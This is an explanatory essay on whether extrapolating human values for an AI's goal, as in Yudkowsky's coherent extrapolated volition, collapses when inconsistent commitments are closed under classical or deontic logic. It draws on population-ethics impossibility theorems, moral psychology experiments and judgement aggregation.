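# Inconsistent human values, deductive closure and the threat of explosion

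## What is value extrapolation, and why would it draw out the consequences of our values?

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value if she were better informed and reasoned better than she does now. The idea has roots in moral philosophy. In the "ideal adviser" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, what is good for someone depends, roughly, on what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for her. AI safety researchers took up the idea because whoever builds a very powerful AI has to give it a goal, and the wishes that people actually express are a poor choice.

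The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what humanity would want if people were better informed and reasoned better, wherever those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two closed boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him, because Fred wanted box A only for the diamond he thought was inside. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known one more fact.

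CEV extends this kind of extrapolation to far harder questions than which box to open. It is meant to work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Knowing more applies to Fred and his boxes. Thinking faster applies to someone who has the facts but has not worked through them. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week of thought. He also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter, as if the same mind had more neurons or computing power. The other two conditions account for people's wish to be better than they are and their influence on one another as they mature. The programmers must supply the first version of the extrapolation procedure.

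Extrapolation still figures in AI development. Anthropic includes it in the document that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. If no universal ethics binds every rational agent, but there is a "basin of consensus" that would emerge from the endorsed growth and extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions, the company wants Claude to be good by the standard of that consensus. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, recounts the motive for CEV, which is that people's current wishes are probably confused, ignorant and inconsistent, but it does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

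One reason to be wary of value extrapolation applies even to a single person, if her values contradict one another and reasoning better partly means seeing what they imply.

### From better reasoning to logical consequences

Suppose a woman believes that it is wrong to buy goods made with forced labour. She also believes, from a reliable report, that a certain factory uses forced labour. She has all the facts she needs, but she still buys the factory's shirts because she has never connected the two beliefs. A faster thinker with the same opinions would notice that they imply buying the shirts is wrong. If the woman noticed this, she might stop buying them, or she might decide that her principle was too strict. An extrapolation of her values that left her unaware of the implication would miss an obvious improvement in her reasoning.

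Descriptions of extrapolation allow for this kind of step. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more self-knowledge and self-control, and consideration of more arguments, including whether they are valid. The companion entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, goes further and requires that people think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a rival alignment target, points out that the words "knew more, thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence. Yudkowsky writes that if there were a chain of moral logic so evident that any open-minded listener would have to follow it, CEV would arrive at its conclusion, though he does not expect that any such chain exists.

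A little logic makes the connection exact. Call each value, principle or moral judgement that a person holds, written as a sentence, one of her commitments. A sentence is a *logical consequence* of a set of sentences when it cannot be false while all of them are true. A set is *consistent* when there is no sentence such that both it and its negation follow from the set. The *deductive closure* of a set A, written Cn(A), is A together with everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions that Cn must meet:

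- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every sentence follows from itself.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Adding premises never removes a consequence.
- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Closing a set a second time adds nothing.

If all the premises of a valid argument belong to A, its conclusion belongs to Cn(A). So a person who considered every valid argument from her own commitments and accepted every conclusion would end up holding the closure of the commitments she started with.

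Nobody does this, because the closure of even one sentence is infinite, and most of it is trivial. For example, "buying the shirts is wrong" implies "buying the shirts is wrong or Mars has two moons", along with every truth of logic. Philosophers call an ideal reasoner who accepts all of these consequences *logically omniscient*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962 and describes its general form, in which an agent who knows something knows all its consequences. This is plainly false of people, yet models of rational belief commonly assume it. Skovgaard-Olsen (2015), in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments*, counts closure and consistency among the minimal requirements that such models impose.

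Isaac Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, explains how the requirement could make sense for limited creatures. He distinguishes what a person is committed to believing from what she believes. Suppose Jones believes that Bill is the father of Joe, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he has not worked it out. When he later does, he fulfils his existing commitments better without taking on a new one. Levi thinks people fall short of their commitments because of failures of memory, limited computing capacity and emotional disturbance, and that a rational agent has an obligation to reduce the shortfall. He adds that the same approach applies to changes in value judgement, but does not pursue the point.

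Levi uses "commitment" more broadly than the definition above, which covers only the sentences a person holds. In his sense, she is committed to their entire closure.

In Levi's terms, "thought faster" can naturally be read as removing the limits on a person's memory and computation, so that she believes and values everything she was already committed to. Skovgaard-Olsen, following Levi, treats closure and consistency as ideals that people approach by educational and technological means, and an AI that extrapolated its users' values would be an extreme example of the technological means. This reading goes beyond Yudkowsky's words, because he defines faster thinking by added computing power, and the person with the banana finds a better plan rather than a theorem. Still, if the improved self has considered all the arguments, it is hard to see which consequences of her own values she could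 have overlooked.

### The transplant set

The trouble comes when the starting commitments are inconsistent. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, quotes a famous example from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A doctor has five dying patients, each of whom needs a different organ. A healthy person whose tissue happens to match is in the hospital for routine tests. The doctor can save the five by cutting this person up and distributing the organs, or do nothing and let the five die. Fanselow reports that almost everyone who hears the case judges that the killing would be wrong. But act-utilitarianism, the view that one ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, implies that the doctor ought to go ahead.

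Now imagine one person who feels the force of both sides and has never thought about such a case. Let k stand for "the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient". Her commitments, which will serve as the *transplant set*, are these five:

- s: the surgeon ought to do what saves the most lives.
- n: the surgeon ought never to kill an innocent person.
- If s, then k.
- If n, then not k.
- c: the surgeon ought to keep her promises.

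The two conditionals connect the general principles to the hospital case. The first holds because the tissue matches and there is no other way to save the five. The second assumes that a surgeon who must never kill an innocent person cannot also have a duty to kill this one. The commitment about promises has no bearing on the case and is included to show what happens to values that play no part in a conflict.

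No two of the five sentences contradict each other. The contradiction takes four of them together, which is why a person might hold all five for years without discomfort. Extrapolation would put an end to that. "Knew more" supplies the facts behind the first conditional, and "thought faster" draws the conclusions:

1. s (a commitment)
2. If s, then k (a commitment)
3. k (from 1 and 2)
4. n (a commitment)
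5. If n, then not k (a commitment)
6. Not k (from 4 and 5)
7. k or z (from 3)
8. z (from 6 and 7)

Here z is any sentence. Line 7 relies on the meaning of "or", because "k or z" is true whenever k is true. Line 8 uses disjunctive syllogism. A detective uses the same rule when he knows that the thief was the cook or the gardener, clears the cook, and concludes that it was the gardener. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives the same argument, deriving B from A and not-A by way of "A or B". People take each of these steps every day without objection.

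If z is "the surgeon ought to break all her promises", the derivation works, and we now have both c, which played no part in the contradiction, and its opposite. The derivation also works if z is "the surgeon ought to kill all six patients". The definition of consequence gives the same result without a derivation. A sentence follows from a set unless the whole set could be true while the sentence is false. Since k and not-k cannot be true together, no counterexample is possible, and every sentence follows from a set that contains both.

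Logicians call this rule *explosion*, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*; Sgaravatti, in *Explosion and reasoning*, states it as the principle that a contradiction entails any proposition. A set of sentences is inconsistent if some sentence and its negation both follow from it, and trivial if every sentence follows from it. Explosion makes every inconsistent set trivial in classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks and mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Alan Weir. A political leader who believes that war is always wrong finds that her country must fight, because people will die if it does not. Explosion would allow her to conclude that, since she is going to war anyway, she might as well bomb civilians, though it would be absurd for her to reason that way.

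If extrapolating a person's values includes closing them under classical consequence, then the closure of the transplant set contains every value and its opposite: kill and do not kill, keep promises and break them. It recommends and condemns every action, so it cannot guide any choice. Adding facts or values cannot help, because classical consequence is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a consequence. The result does not depend on what the person cared about. Every inconsistent set has the same closure, namely all the sentences of the language, so a saint and a tyrant with one contradiction each would have identical extrapolated values. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, borrows Peter Gärdenfors's phrase "epistemic hell" for the corresponding state of belief, which is useless for inquiry, for deciding what to do, and in particular for finding a way out of the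 inconsistency. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to mean that the AI acts only on the coherent parts of the result. That restriction is not enough if closure has already set every sentence beside its negation.

Responses either adopt a weaker logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, or repair the commitments before drawing any consequences from them.

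## Are human values inconsistent in a way that logic can register?

The transplant set is an invented example. Explosion threatens value extrapolation only if real people's commitments also contradict one another, and much of what people call a conflict of values is not a logical contradiction.

Someone on a diet may want to eat a slice of cake and also want not to eat it. Both descriptions of her can be true. "She wants to eat the cake" is contradicted by "it is not the case that she wants to eat the cake", which is false of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains the same point for duties. If OA means that an agent ought to do A, its contradictory is ¬OA, "it is not the case that she ought to do A". The sentence O¬A means something different, "she ought to refrain from A", and a person can accept it alongside OA.

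This is why the transplant set needs the conditional "if n, then not k", which means that if the surgeon has a duty not to kill, she has no duty to kill. Without it, she would have two duties that she cannot both fulfil. Her situation would be painful but logically consistent, although there are formal arguments, based on widely accepted principles about obligation, that it also leads to a contradiction.

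Whether human values are logically inconsistent therefore depends largely on how an extrapolation records them. If an AI recorded the dieter's wants as facts about her, its description would be consistent. If it recorded only what she wants, it would have "she eats the cake" and "she does not eat the cake", and in classical logic every statement follows from that contradiction.

### Principles that clash only in some circumstances

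Many moral conflicts arise between general principles that rarely conflict. In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world, and inconsistent otherwise.

The encyclopedia entry applies the test to criminal defence attorneys. An attorney must keep her clients' disclosures confidential, but she must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client who commits perjury. These duties often conflict, but they pass Marcus's test because an attorney could obey both in a world where clients never lie under oath. The principles s and n in the transplant set also pass, since in some possible world saving the most lives never requires killing an innocent person. Even a single rule can conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*,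 a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which; if she refuses, both will die. Her duty to save each child conflicts with her duty to save the other, but the rule that parents must save their children passes the test because parents could follow it completely in a world without such guards.

Facts about the actual world can remove this consistency. Take the attorney's rules as descriptions of what she does, and add one fact:

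1. The attorney never reveals what a client tells her in confidence.
2. The attorney tells the court whenever a client admits to her that he lied under oath.
3. A client has admitted to her, in confidence, that he lied under oath.

Sentences 1 and 3 imply that she does not tell the court about this client, and 2 and 3 imply that she does. No possible world makes all three sentences true, though many make the first two true. If we write the rules as duties instead, we reach a contradiction only by adding the premise that the same act cannot be both required and forbidden.

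Marcus's test applies only to the rules, but an extrapolation that includes "knew more" must also include the facts. It doesn't help the attorney to learn that her duties are compatible in some other world. An AI that extrapolated a person's values for use in this world would add facts about many courts, hospitals and wars, and a single conflict between those values in any of these settings would be enough for explosion.

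But people may not hold their principles as strictly as this argument requires. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. Almost everyone who agrees with him still believes in repaying debts. They take the principle to have an exception for serious harm, and perhaps they always did. Likewise, if the woman with the transplant set believes only that killing an innocent person is normally wrong, her commitments do not imply "not k", so there is no contradiction. Some apparent contradictions may arise because a principle is written down more strictly than the person holds it.

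### Principles that no world can satisfy

The best evidence for a deeper inconsistency comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well their lives go. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Most people reject this. But Parfit also found an argument for it, the mere addition argument, in which each step seems acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* presents the argument with diagrams, but made-up numbers work just as well.

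- Population A has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100.
- Population A+ has the same people, still at 100, and another 10 billion at 60. The extra people have lives well worth living and their existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A.
- Population B has 20 billion people, all at 85. Average welfare is higher than in A+ (85 against 80) and there is no inequality, so B seems better than A+.

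If A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A, provided that we can always compare two populations. We can keep repeating the two steps from B, in the same proportions. After 29 rounds, we reach a population Z of more than five quintillion people, each with a welfare below 1. By the same reasoning, Z is better than A.

A person who accepts every step and still thinks Z is worse than A has contradictory commitments. The argument uses no facts about the actual world, and her commitments rank possible populations, so they contradict one another whichever populations exist.

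She could escape by deciding that adding happy people sometimes makes things worse, or by accepting Z. Both exits look less inviting after a theorem that Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved from weaker premises. No ranking of populations, he showed, can meet all of these five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
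- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be outweighed if enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person can be outweighed if enough worse-off people rise to the level she falls to.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
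- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The last condition replaces the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. Even someone who accepts a vast population of people with lives barely worth living may reject one that also contains people in agony.

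The proof uses five populations. Level 1 is the lowest level of welfare at which life is worth living, and levels 2 and 3 are the next two up. x, y, u and w stand for numbers of people, chosen large enough for the conditions to apply.

| Population | Members | Why it is at least as good as the one above it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | x + y + w people at level 3 | |
| P2 | x people with excellent lives, y + u people at level 3 | Weak Quality Addition, helped by Non-Extreme Priority |
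| P3 | x + y people with excellent lives, u people with terrible lives | Non-Extreme Priority, used many times |
| P4 | x + y people with excellent lives, w people at level 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| P5 | x + y + w people at levels 1 and 2 | Non-Elitism, used many times |

Between P2 and P3, for example, u people fall from level 3 into misery, one person and one small step at a time, and each step raises enough others to excellence to make up for the loss. "At least as good as" is transitive, so if P3 is at least as good as P2 and P2 is at least as good as P1, then P3 is at least as good as P1. The comparisons in the table therefore imply that P5 is at least as good as P1. But the two populations are the same size and everyone in P1 is better off than everyone in P5, so P1 is better by Egalitarian Dominance, which is a contradiction.

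Arrhenius concludes that our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent, so at least one of them must be false. Philosophers disagree about which. *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online guide to utilitarianism, lists five main approaches, and each gives up at least one of the conditions.

Defenders of the total view, who rank populations by the sum of welfare, reject Weak Quality Addition. Enough people at level 1 always have more total welfare than any fixed number of excellent lives, even after subtracting a great deal of agony. Michael Huemer defends the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* and holds that the intuition against it is among the best candidates for revision.

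Three other approaches violate Weak Non-Sadism. On the average view, adding many mildly happy people can lower the average more than adding a few tormented ones. The view also implies that it would be an improvement to replace a world containing one constantly tortured person with a world of millions whose torture is very slightly milder. Variable value theories make each extra happy life count for less as the population grows, so that the total approaches a ceiling, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 2. A large enough population of excellent lives is then better than any number of drab ones. But in the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version, adding people in torment can be better than adding happy people. Critical level theories have the same implication. They count a life in favour of an outcome only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and in the usual versions lives below the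 threshold count against the outcome even when they are worth living. Enough of those lives can then be worse than some number of terrible ones. Defenders of these three approaches already think that adding happy people can make things worse, so they have less reason than others to find Weak Non-Sadism compelling.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. One version disregards the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the outcomes compared. If P1 and P5 have no members in common, neither is better and Egalitarian Dominance fails, which is a lot to give up. Parfit imagined a woman who will have a disabled child if she conceives now and a healthy one if she waits a few months. They would be different children, so on this version waiting is no better, though most people think she ought to wait. *Reconstructing Arrhenius*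 lists six impossibility theorems by Arrhenius, and Egalitarian Dominance is also a premise of all of them.

Two further escapes change the structure of the ranking. Parfit suggested that the best things in life disappear one after another on the way from A to Z, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only muzak and potatoes are left, and that no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for the loss. If small steps connect the best lives to the drab ones, this has an odd result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with days. Some number of days of one kind must outweigh any number of days that are only marginally worse, perhaps by one pinprick. Non-Elitism fails at that point. Arrhenius's proof assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare lie between any two. He argues that the assumption is harmless, because if welfare were continuous one could pick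 out a finely spaced series of levels and run the proof on those. But someone can still keep all five conditions by denying that any finite series of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a drab one. This is hard to believe, since a second of mild pain, added often enough, seems able to ruin any life.

The other structural escape is to deny that "better than" is transitive, which leaves people with circular preferences. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorems without transitivity, in terms of what one ought to choose, so that a person faces a choice in which every option is wrong. The restated principles would pass Marcus's test, because people could obey them all in a world where nobody ever affects the size of a population. The principles about which populations are better would still fail it, because they conflict in every world.

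In *Population axiology*, Greaves writes that choosing a theory in this field apparently means choosing which intuition to give up. If a person is firmly committed to all the intuitions, along with transitivity and the assumption about levels, then the closure of those commitments under classical consequence contains every statement, even without facts about hospitals or courts.

The theorem proves that an attractive set of commitments is inconsistent, but it is less clear that many people hold all of them. Few have ever considered Non-Elitism, and someone who finds a principle plausible on first reading may not be committed to it without exception. Not all specialists reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The forum post *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* presents a joint statement whose signatories include some who think the conclusion is true, some who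 are unsure but think the answer matters little, and some who think it makes no sense.

### Do unstable answers show contradictory values?

Psychologists have found many cases in which people's moral judgements shift with details that should not matter. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise protects against this. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into its path. Participants rated each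 action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

Order had a large effect on ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. Of the participants who saw Push and Switch, 24% gave both the same rating when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For those who saw Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

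Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, the proportion who rated the two cases equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. The change was smaller among the other philosophers (42% to 52%), though the difference between these groups could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but these instructions did not reduce the effect.

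The same people also answered questions about disasters. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and the options are to save 200 for certain or to take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first question they saw described the options by how many would die, compared with 32% when it described equivalent options by how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed that order affects philosophers as well.

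Carelessness alone cannot explain these results. Random errors would scatter the answers in both directions and leave the averages alike, whereas here the first case shifted answers to the second in a predictable direction. But this bias does not show that anyone holds contradictory values, since circumstances can change a person's answer without that person having two conflicting values. Each participant saw the trolley cases in only one order, so nobody in the experiment both asserted and denied that Switch is as bad as Push, and the disagreement is between groups of people.

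The disaster questions come closer to showing that individuals are inconsistent, because each participant answered one question about deaths and another about lives saved, though the disasters and the figures differed. But answers to the second question moved towards an even split, as we would expect if some people noticed the similarity and tried to match their earlier choice. The psychologist David Mandel has also argued that changing your choice with the wording can be rational if you take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their data. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect on the second question as on the first, and a smaller effect on experts, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

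The trolley results have several possible explanations. A participant may hold two conflicting commitments, one to saving the most lives and one against killing, and the order of the cases may determine which comes to mind. She would then resemble the woman with the transplant set. She may instead have one settled view that the order distorts, or no view of Switch until someone asks. However, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, and their answers shifted just as much. This counts against the last explanation, unless they were wrong about themselves. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to show the same person both answers and see whether she stood by both.

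People's principles may be steadier than their judgements of cases, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2015 experiment, the order of the cases made no noticeable difference to how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order, 62% in the other), which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. An earlier study by the same two researchers had found a gap of 16 percentage points. An AI could also create a contradiction by recording people's answers carelessly. If it wrote down every answer a person might give under every order and wording, it would list both "Switch is as bad as Push" and "Switch is less bad than Push" as that person's commitments, even though the person may never have held both.

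### Could coherence cost too much?

Anyone can make a set of values consistent by discarding enough of them, so what matters is how much must be discarded. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) observe in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that critics seem to have found repugnant implications in every consistent set of moral principles that anyone has defended. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that I ought to plug myself into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A strict theory of duties might imply that I ought not to break a promise to meet you for lunch in order to save the victim of a car crash.

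The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raised the corresponding worry about CEV in *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014). He wrote that perhaps nobody can make human values coherent without sacrificing some of their most central tenets. His example begins with a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support, cut off from everyone else, while electrodes keep their brains in the greatest possible pleasure. Nearly everyone finds this future unacceptable, and Häggström thinks the reason is that its inhabitants have nothing to strive for. In a better future, F1, people do strive for something, so they must lack something. F2 is exactly like F1 except that they have it. F2 is better than F1 almost by definition, since otherwise the thing was not worth striving for. If people in F2 still lack something worth having, there is a better future F3, and so on. Häggström fears that the series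 soon arrives back at the beds and electrodes, in which case no future would satisfy us.

An endless series of ever better futures would mean only that no future is the best one, which is no more contradictory than there being no largest number. There is an inconsistency if the series ends in the future with the electrodes, because that future would then be both better than F1, by the chain of improvements, and worse than F1, by our first reaction to it.

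A commenter on the post disputes the step from F1 to F2, suggesting that what is good for us may be a whole sequence: thinking through our goals, finding some of them worthwhile, working out the means, running into unexpected obstacles, overcoming them, succeeding, and reflecting on how we grew. If so, F1 and F2 differ in more than one respect. A climber who dreams of reaching a summit would not be grateful to be taken there by helicopter, because she would miss the climb.

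This reply works for climbing but not for everything. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a childhood cancer would be delighted if someone handed it to her tomorrow. For goods like the cure, the step from F1 to F2 is sound, and we should want each of them as soon as possible. Häggström's series therefore reaches an empty future only if no valuable pursuits remain once we have all such goods. Mathematics, music, sport and raising children seem likely to remain, so his example probably doesn't reveal a contradiction. The commenter concedes that a more complicated theory of the good life may be harder to build into an AI. Häggström does not know how serious the example is, and he adds that some other inconsistency might be unavoidable. Arrhenius's theorem is a stronger candidate, since anyone who accepts its assumptions must give up a condition that looks compelling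 on its own.

### Consistent people, inconsistent majority

CEV is meant to extrapolate humanity and not one person, and a group can have inconsistent views even if none of its members does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how this happens when a group votes on connected sentences. Suppose three people consider part of the transplant set:

| | s: the surgeon ought to do what saves the most lives | If s, then k | k: the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient |
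|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ann accepts the principle and its consequence. Ben accepts the principle but doubts that the transplants would work, so he denies that it calls for the killing. Cleo agrees that the principle would call for the killing but rejects the principle. Each of them is consistent, yet a majority accepts s, a majority accepts "if s, then k", and a majority rejects k. An AI that took a majority vote on each sentence and then closed the results under classical consequence would derive every sentence. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting, because no method that treats all people alike and all sentences alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

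Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction. If each person's views are consistent and closed under consequence, then so is the set of sentences they all accept. Yudkowsky proposes something similar when he restricts CEV to wishes that agree. But there is no sentence in the table that Ann, Ben and Cleo all accept, so an AI that acted only on what they all accept would have no answer for the surgeon.

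## How can one conflict of obligations make everything obligatory?

A duty to kill the healthy patient (OA) and a duty not to kill him (O¬A) do not by themselves contradict each other, since the contradictory of OA is ¬OA (there is no duty to kill him). Deriving a contradiction from them requires further principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

Its basic symbol is O, for "it ought to be that". Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a duty to refrain, so A is permitted when ¬O¬A. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, developed from work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds four principles to classical logic:

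- Deontic consistency: if OA, then ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Inheritance: if B follows from A, then OB follows from OA.
- Aggregation: if OA and OB, then O(A and B).
- Necessitation: every truth of logic is obligatory. Most logicians keep this one for technical convenience.

The principles come from a simple picture in which some ways the world could be are acceptable and the rest are not. OA is true when A holds in every acceptable world. Whatever follows from A then holds in all those worlds too, which gives inheritance. If A and B each hold in all of them, so does "A and B", which gives aggregation. Deontic consistency holds as long as at least one world is acceptable.

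Despite its name, the system is controversial. In a survey in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013), Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara write that most researchers probably reject at least one of the system's theorems on some common reading of "ought".

We used deontic consistency in the transplant set without naming it. In the new notation, k is O(she kills him), and n is O(she never kills an innocent person). Never killing an innocent person implies not killing this one, so inheritance gives O(she does not kill him), and deontic consistency then gives "not k". The conditional "if n, then not k" combines these two steps. "If s, then k" uses a stronger version of inheritance, which covers whatever follows from a duty given the facts. Here the relevant fact is that she cannot save the most lives without killing him. We could avoid inheritance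 by reading s and n as collections of separate duties, one for each situation, but we would still need deontic consistency to reach "not k".

### From one conflict to every obligation

Suppose the surgeon ought to kill the patient and ought not to. By deontic consistency, the second duty implies that it is not the case that she ought to kill him. That contradicts the first duty, and by explosion every sentence follows, whether or not it is about duties.

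The obvious remedy is to give up deontic consistency and admit that an act can be both obligatory and forbidden. This removes the contradiction, but the remaining principles still lead to disaster:

1. O(she kills him)
2. O(she does not kill him)
3. O(she kills him and does not kill him) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. "She kills him and does not kill him" implies B. (explosion)
5. OB (from 3 and 4, by inheritance)

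OB follows from OA and O¬A for any sentence B. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) give both derivations in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* and call this result *deontic explosion*.

The damage is narrower than before, because the five lines imply only that the moon ought to be made of cheese, not that it is. An AI that reasoned this way could still have accurate beliefs about the world, but its values would be useless. It would conclude that the surgeon ought to keep her promises and ought to break them. Every act would be forbidden as well as obligatory, so nothing would be permitted.

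In the picture of acceptable worlds, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world. There is no world in which the surgeon both kills the patient and spares him, so if she must do both, no world is acceptable. Every sentence is then true in all the acceptable worlds, just as every patient in an empty ward has a fever, and so everything is obligatory.

Hilpinen and McNamara object to line 3. Suppose I promise one friend that I will meet Mary and another that I will not. I now have two duties, and I could fulfil either one. It is much stranger to suppose that I have a single duty to both meet Mary and not meet her. Aggregation, inheritance and explosion together make the two situations equivalent, so in any logic with all three, my two duties imply an impossible one.

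### Two arguments against moral dilemmas

The surgeon's conflict is over a single act. More often, duties conflict because they require different acts and a person cannot do both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student felt that he ought to join the Free French forces and also ought to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. Philosophers call it a moral dilemma when a person has two such duties and neither overrides the other.

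McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out two ways of deriving a contradiction from a dilemma. One uses inheritance and deontic consistency:

1. The student ought to join the Free French.
2. He ought to stay with his mother.
3. He cannot do both, so joining implies not staying.
4. He ought not to stay. (from 1 and 3, by inheritance)
5. It is not the case that he ought not to stay. (from 2, by deontic consistency)

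The other argument starts from the same three lines and uses aggregation, together with the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. He ought to join and to stay. (by aggregation)
2. He can join and stay. (because "ought" implies "can")

This contradicts the fact that he cannot do both. In standard deontic logic, "ought implies can" rules out only obligations to do the logically impossible, so deriving the contradiction requires a stronger version that covers what a person can do in his circumstances.

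The argument from deontic consistency works directly only for conflicts between two duties. For example, someone who has promised lifts to three friends but has room for only two passengers can keep any two of the promises, but not all three. To derive a contradiction, we must first combine two of these duties into one, which again requires aggregation.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject at least one principle in each argument. Deontic consistency is the hardest to reject. McConnell derives it from two claims that seem true by definition: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, wrote in 1965 that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. McConnell also quotes the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that an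 act both required and forbidden would "put an end to all ethical judgment". Ross did not explain how, but deontic explosion is one way it could happen.

"Ought implies can" has many defenders and some everyday counterexamples. If I owe you $100 by tonight and have just spent my last money, I seem to have an obligation I cannot meet. The logician Richmond Thomason distinguished two uses of "ought" that may explain this. When we judge someone, we consider the options she once had, but when we deliberate, we consider only the options available now. Lemmon and Roger Trigg went further and took dilemmas themselves to refute the principle. But Lemmon's 1962 proposal kept both aggregation and inheritance, and Lou Goble points out in his chapter for Gabbay and colleagues that this combination leads to deontic explosion.

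Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen instead rejected aggregation. They held that the student ought to do each of the two things but denied that he ought to do both. McConnell gives two reasons for keeping the principle. It seems natural that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them, and obligation resembles necessity, which aggregates. Rejecting the principle would also block some ordinary reasoning. Suppose that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and that he ought not to fight. He surely ought to perform alternative service, but we can draw that conclusion only by combining the two duties.

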